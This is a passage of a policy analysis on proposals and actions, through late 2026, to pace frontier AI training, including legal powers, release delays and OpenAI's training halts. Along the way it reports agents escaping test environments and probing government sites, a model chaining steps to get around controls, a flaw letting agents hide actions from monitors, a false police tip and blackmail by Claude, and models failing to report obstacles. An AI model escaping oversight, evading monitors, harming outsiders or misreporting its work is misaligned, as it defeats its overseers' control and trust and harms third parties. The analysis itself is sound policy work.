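The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would otherwise make the limit on computing power less effective every year. It would stop frontier training altogether, and is the most complete solution to the problem of a rival continuing while others stop. It would also require the most from governments, which would have to inspect small clusters of chips and police research. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in signing.

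Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A court order could restrict training directly and bind all five companies at once. But the nonprofits have a hard case to make. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge that developing a dangerous technology is unfair or unlawful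 when lawmakers have chosen to allow it. Company leaders may also give fewer warnings if theirs are quoted against them in court.

| Proposal | Who could act | What they could stop or slow | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's June report | CAISI | Nothing; it would test and advise | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | A federal agency, perhaps through the courts | Deployment, and in extreme cases use | Not directly |
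| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | Sale of a model, if reviews became mandatory | No |
| Altman and Pachocki's international organisation | Unsettled | Frontier development | Yes, in principle |
| Employees' petition | Nobody yet | Nothing yet; it would prepare the tools | Perhaps later |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | Not directly |
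| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Development, release or internal use of a particular model | Yes, in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | The running of a dangerous model | Probably not |
| Sanders's moratorium | Congress | New data centres | Indirectly |
| Draft treaty | The governments that sign it | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Yes |
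| Public Citizen's lawsuit | A court in San Francisco | Development of the most advanced models | Yes, if the plaintiffs win |

### The Trump administration

The White House has been reluctant to impose rules on AI companies, but it has intervened abruptly when a particular model worried it. In May President Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI security a few hours before the ceremony, and said the next day that such an order "gets in the way" of leading China, according to *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

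President Trump's executive order asks developers to let federal agencies review certain models 30 days before release, as Mondaq's *Executive order creates voluntary regulatory regime of frontier AI models* explains. Officials are meant to use the time to find and fix security weaknesses that a model could exploit. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump signs executive order establishing AI cybersecurity and frontier model framework* notes that the order does not define "covered frontier models" and that companies don't have to take part. Developers can keep training during those 30 days and use the finished model for their own research.

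Ten days after he signed it, the government used a much older power, export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Hengesbaugh's *US government order forces commercial suspension of two frontier AI models* describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that officials were responding to claims that users could get around the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5, and use it to create cyber threats.

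Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely and restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials thought it had similar abilities. These were the strongest government actions against frontier models in 2026, and both concerned who could use a finished model. They show that the United States can act within hours, and why a company might want a judge involved.

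Outsiders can't easily tell what now triggers a government review. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes that officials keep their detailed tests classified but publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. A public threshold would also help with pacing AI development, since rivals could see that the same rule applied to everyone.

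Altman said in late July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with the White House, Axios reported. Trump's main response to the September calls was a voluntary agreement with six AI companies, which does not limit the pace of training. He had earlier worried that a voluntary review might hold America back, so he was unlikely to order a slowdown. His administration has also argued that international rules on AI would hinder the United States in competing with China.

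American allies worry instead about an American "kill switch" on the AI they depend on. People abroad began to talk about one after the June order, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back, according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. Altman's plan for an American-led forum, with access to models as the reward for compliance, would add to that worry.

### Europe and China

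The European Union has the broadest powers in force over frontier models. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because under the Commission's guidelines a provider's duty to assess serious risks begins with the large training run. But the Act's strongest remedy is to keep a model out of Europe or have it withdrawn, so a developer could accept that and continue training elsewhere, such as in Texas.

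The Commission may soon test the limits of the research exemption. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, over agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers those tests, but if the Commission succeeds, European law could affect how American companies develop their models as well as what they sell. That would probably make testing safer and might slow the work slightly, but it probably wouldn't limit how quickly models improve.

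China also wants international rules. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, as an alternative to leadership by a small group of countries or companies. But its commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script, which isn't surprising, since he had combined it with a request to deny China chips.

China's own rules do little to slow training. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI cover services for the Chinese public and exclude research that a company keeps to itself. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but these would limit what companies send abroad, and the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The Chinese state could probably halt a domestic developer's training with an informal instruction, but it has shown no sign of wanting to.

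### Could any government slow training now?

No American official has clear legal authority to order frontier developers to train more slowly. Export controls come closest. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so an order covering an unreleased model could keep foreign staff from working on it. This could badly disrupt a company that employs many of them, but the company could continue with American staff. Export controls are also a strange basis for a safety pause because their purpose is to keep technology from foreigners.

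The US government has used the Defense Production Act to gather information about AI training, but not to limit it. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Act requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could revive it. Officials would then know when large runs were under way, which would help them verify a slowdown or pause, but they would need another law to stop a run.

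Governments can therefore delay releases much more easily than they can slow training, and delaying a release may not slow training even indirectly. A company that can't sell a model loses revenue, and a long enough ban would leave it less to spend on the next one. In the short run, though, the chips it would have used to serve customers are free for research. A company whose model was off the market for 19 days could have spent that time training the next model with more computing power than usual.

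## Have the developers slowed any of their work?

OpenAI voluntarily halted some of its training twice in 2026, once for two weeks and once for about six days. It did so without a law, an antitrust waiver or any promise from its rivals. No American official clearly has the authority to order a developer to train more slowly. News reports called both halts "pauses", but they also used that word for delayed releases and for cutting test models off from the internet. A company can do any of these things and still improve its models as fast as before.

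### Late releases

Developers delayed releases long before 2026. Starting in February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but didn't release it publicly until March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime, so the delay probably hurt Anthropic's business a great deal.

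Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public, then released a safer version in June. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic product executive Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The public waited about two months, while Anthropic's researchers were already using the model.

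OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra partly because of its own safety framework. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it promised to slow work on the model until the required safeguards were ready. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, so the delay seems to have been the company's own decision.

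OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. So a framework can get a company to slow down, in this case for four weeks. But OpenAI itself judged both the danger and the safeguards, and according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it was already rewriting the framework.

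An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was "a certain number of weeks" late, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

### OpenAI's two training halts

Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

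OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company did not answer a question about when the slowdown began. If the hold on the largest run began around 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it lasted a little over five weeks. Smaller training runs and product work continued, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI did not mention stopping pre-training.

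The second halt came in late September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The immediate cause was a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

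OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, about six days later, but didn't announce this until 23 October. The delay did little harm because no other developer had stopped. In a coordinated pause, rivals could have kept their own training paused for three weeks without knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

The second halt produced security fixes, so the first had evidently not been enough. OpenAI had kept a few connections open during training for tasks such as logging and identity checks. It had AI agents attack these connections and found that nearly all had flaws that allowed some internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026).

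In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes, Reuters reported.

OpenAI's halts were useful for security but too short for most of the research that Amodei wants time for. Six days can be enough to patch software, but understanding why a model misbehaves takes much longer. Anthropic needed about a year to explain Claude's blackmail.

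Anthropic did not halt training that summer, although its models had also broken into real systems. According to Axios, Anthropic said on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It had some reason to consider its case less serious than OpenAI's, because its models had been given internet access by accident while OpenAI's had broken out. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced any halt.

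### Activities the companies suspended

A company can also stop one dangerous activity and continue the rest. By July, OpenAI had paused internal use of a new model designed to work for long periods, after incidents in which the model got around the company's controls. The model could take a series of steps that each looked acceptable but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring to examine the whole series.

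On 9 October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its paper *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, and will do so until it considers its safeguards sufficient. This should make another break-in less likely. It may also slow some research, since models can't practise on the live web, but it doesn't limit how capable the models become.

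The companies themselves decided on every measure below, whereas the government ordered Anthropic's model withdrawals in June.

| Kind | Developer | What it delayed or stopped | When (2026) and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | From 7 April; a safer version followed in June |
| Release | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Some weeks, until 3 September |
| Release | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Announced on 30 November |
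| Training | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks after the July break-in |
| Training | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August; start date not disclosed |
| Training | OpenAI | Its most capable models | About six days, until 1 October |
| Training | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | From November until at least January |
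| Activity | OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | By July; length not disclosed |
| Activity | Anthropic | Live internet access in internal evaluations | From 9 October |
| Activity | OpenAI | Internet access during frontier training | From 1 October, with no end date |
| Rate of growth | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model, announced on 30 November |

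Only Anthropic's 14-day wait directly targets the rate of capability growth, and Anthropic announced it less than a week ago.

### Did progress slow after 12 September?

Developers showed little sign of slowing down in the weeks after Amodei's September essay. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That month, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI research experiments more efficiently than human experts.

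In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol the same month, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2. It also found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

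OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. These results don't show that safety work kept up with capabilities.

Releases are a poor guide to recent decisions because developers begin work on a model months before they release it. If a model takes six months from the start of its main training run to release, a developer that decided on 12 September to start half as many runs would keep releasing models at its usual rate until mid-March. Anthropic's delayed pre-training run was not due to start until November, so any gap the delay causes in the company's releases should appear in 2027.

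Tests of the models can't yet show whether developers have slowed down either. METR published its latest time horizon estimates on 20 November, 69 days after Amodei's essay, and they show a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow by about 55% in 69 days. If every developer had halved its pace on the day of the essay, and the change had affected its models immediately, time horizons would have grown by about 24%. They would then be about a fifth shorter than otherwise, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates for a single model.

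OpenAI's halts lasted about 20 days in total. By the same arithmetic, even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped for that long, which it didn't, its models' time horizons would be only about 12% shorter.

METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. This is better evidence than the releases because it covers models the public hasn't seen. Much of the evidence must predate Amodei's essay, so Anthropic could have slowed down since, but it had been accelerating until recently.

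The companies have promised more care with each model, but apparently not fewer training runs. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, that would cut the amount of monitored work by about a sixth. The loss is mostly one-off. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, two months of progress would make up for it, and growth would then continue at the old rate.

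All of this is consistent with what the companies mean by pacing. Amodei wrote that "progress will still seem fast", and OpenAI wrote that "the point is not to stop progress". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay, according to Axios. OpenAI's summer halt fits Toner's definition even if the company's models improved as quickly over the year as they would have without it.

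### Why critics doubt the companies' motives

A cynic can attribute much of what the companies said in 2026 to commercial motives rather than worry. Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, published its June essay days after it filed to sell shares. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing".

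A few months earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026).

The cynic can explain the requests for regulation too, as regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller in the Washington Examiner, argues that only rich companies could afford the independent tests Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't staff the compliance work. If the rules also discouraged open models, businesses would have to pay companies such as Anthropic for access to their models.

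Sacks's challenge to the companies to slow down without waiting for the government is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In an interview on 14 September, he said the companies seemed to be using their basic duty to make their products safe as a bargaining chip, 凤凰网 reported. He did support some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were truly independent.

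The administration's message was inconsistent. Six days before that interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios.

### What have the companies given up?

OpenAI had already done some of what Sacks asked for. It halted training in the summer without an exemption, and did so again less than two weeks after his interview. It still had the second-ranked model in November, which also weakens the companies' claim that nobody can slow down alone. A company can evidently stop for a few weeks without falling far behind, though a year-long halt would be very different.

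The halts are also evidence against the idea that the alarm is marketing. OpenAI had to admit that it had lost control of its models, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These disclosures could lead to lawsuits as well as attract customers. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the July break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This is a small sum for OpenAI, and the lost research time probably mattered more.

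The most visible cost was the delay to OpenAI's share offering, which Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* on the day of Amodei's essay. Asked about timing, Altman said "I would say not 2026", as quoted in Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. The Jerusalem Post's *Altman says OpenAI's IPO 'won't happen this year'* reports that he thought that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public".

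Postponing the offering delayed a very large payment to OpenAI, so it is some evidence that Altman was serious. But investors might have paid less for the shares while OpenAI was explaining why its agents had hacked other companies. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November and announced its training delay afterwards. A cynic would say that Anthropic waited until it had the money, but a newly listed company takes a risk when it tells shareholders that its next model will be late.

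Anthropic rejects the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei wrote in August that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", Fortune (2026) reported. The rules Anthropic proposed in June support his claim, because they would apply only to developers with very large AI revenues or research budgets, which would exempt Miller's ten-person start-up. A slowdown that froze the current ranking of developers would help Anthropic much more than those rules would.

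Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, Axios reported. Such lobbying would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public requests for oversight. It would also suggest that the company wanted to avoid the burden of audits itself, since it would have had reason to support them if they mainly kept out smaller competitors.

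The companies also have a safety argument for continuing to train models. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and defend against rogue agents. This is plausible, and OpenAI's agents found flaws in the company's own defences. But a company can use the argument to justify any new model, and Pachocki himself warned that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

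### The people who left

Some of the harshest criticism has come from the companies' own staff. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

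OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff by mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would leave without a pause. If he is right about the departures, OpenAI had a commercial reason to halt training. The halt would then be weaker evidence of good intentions, but employees would also be able to pressure a company without government help.

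By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI's two halts support that reply, but a company can halt training after an accident and still have a culture that makes accidents likely. Robinson's criticism matters because he was in a better position than most to judge that culture, and because outsiders rely on those reports to decide whether OpenAI's models are safe.

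On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. Frontier developers depend on a small number of skilled people, so if enough of them left, it could slow the companies more than a petition would. Their departure would also make it harder for the companies to present themselves as the careful ones.

The drawback of leaving is that the people most likely to object to a dangerous training run would be gone when it started. Outsiders also depend on employees to report a run that a company has promised not to do. A researcher whose warnings managers ignore loses little influence by leaving, but someone who can still stop a run, or tell others about it, may do more good by staying.
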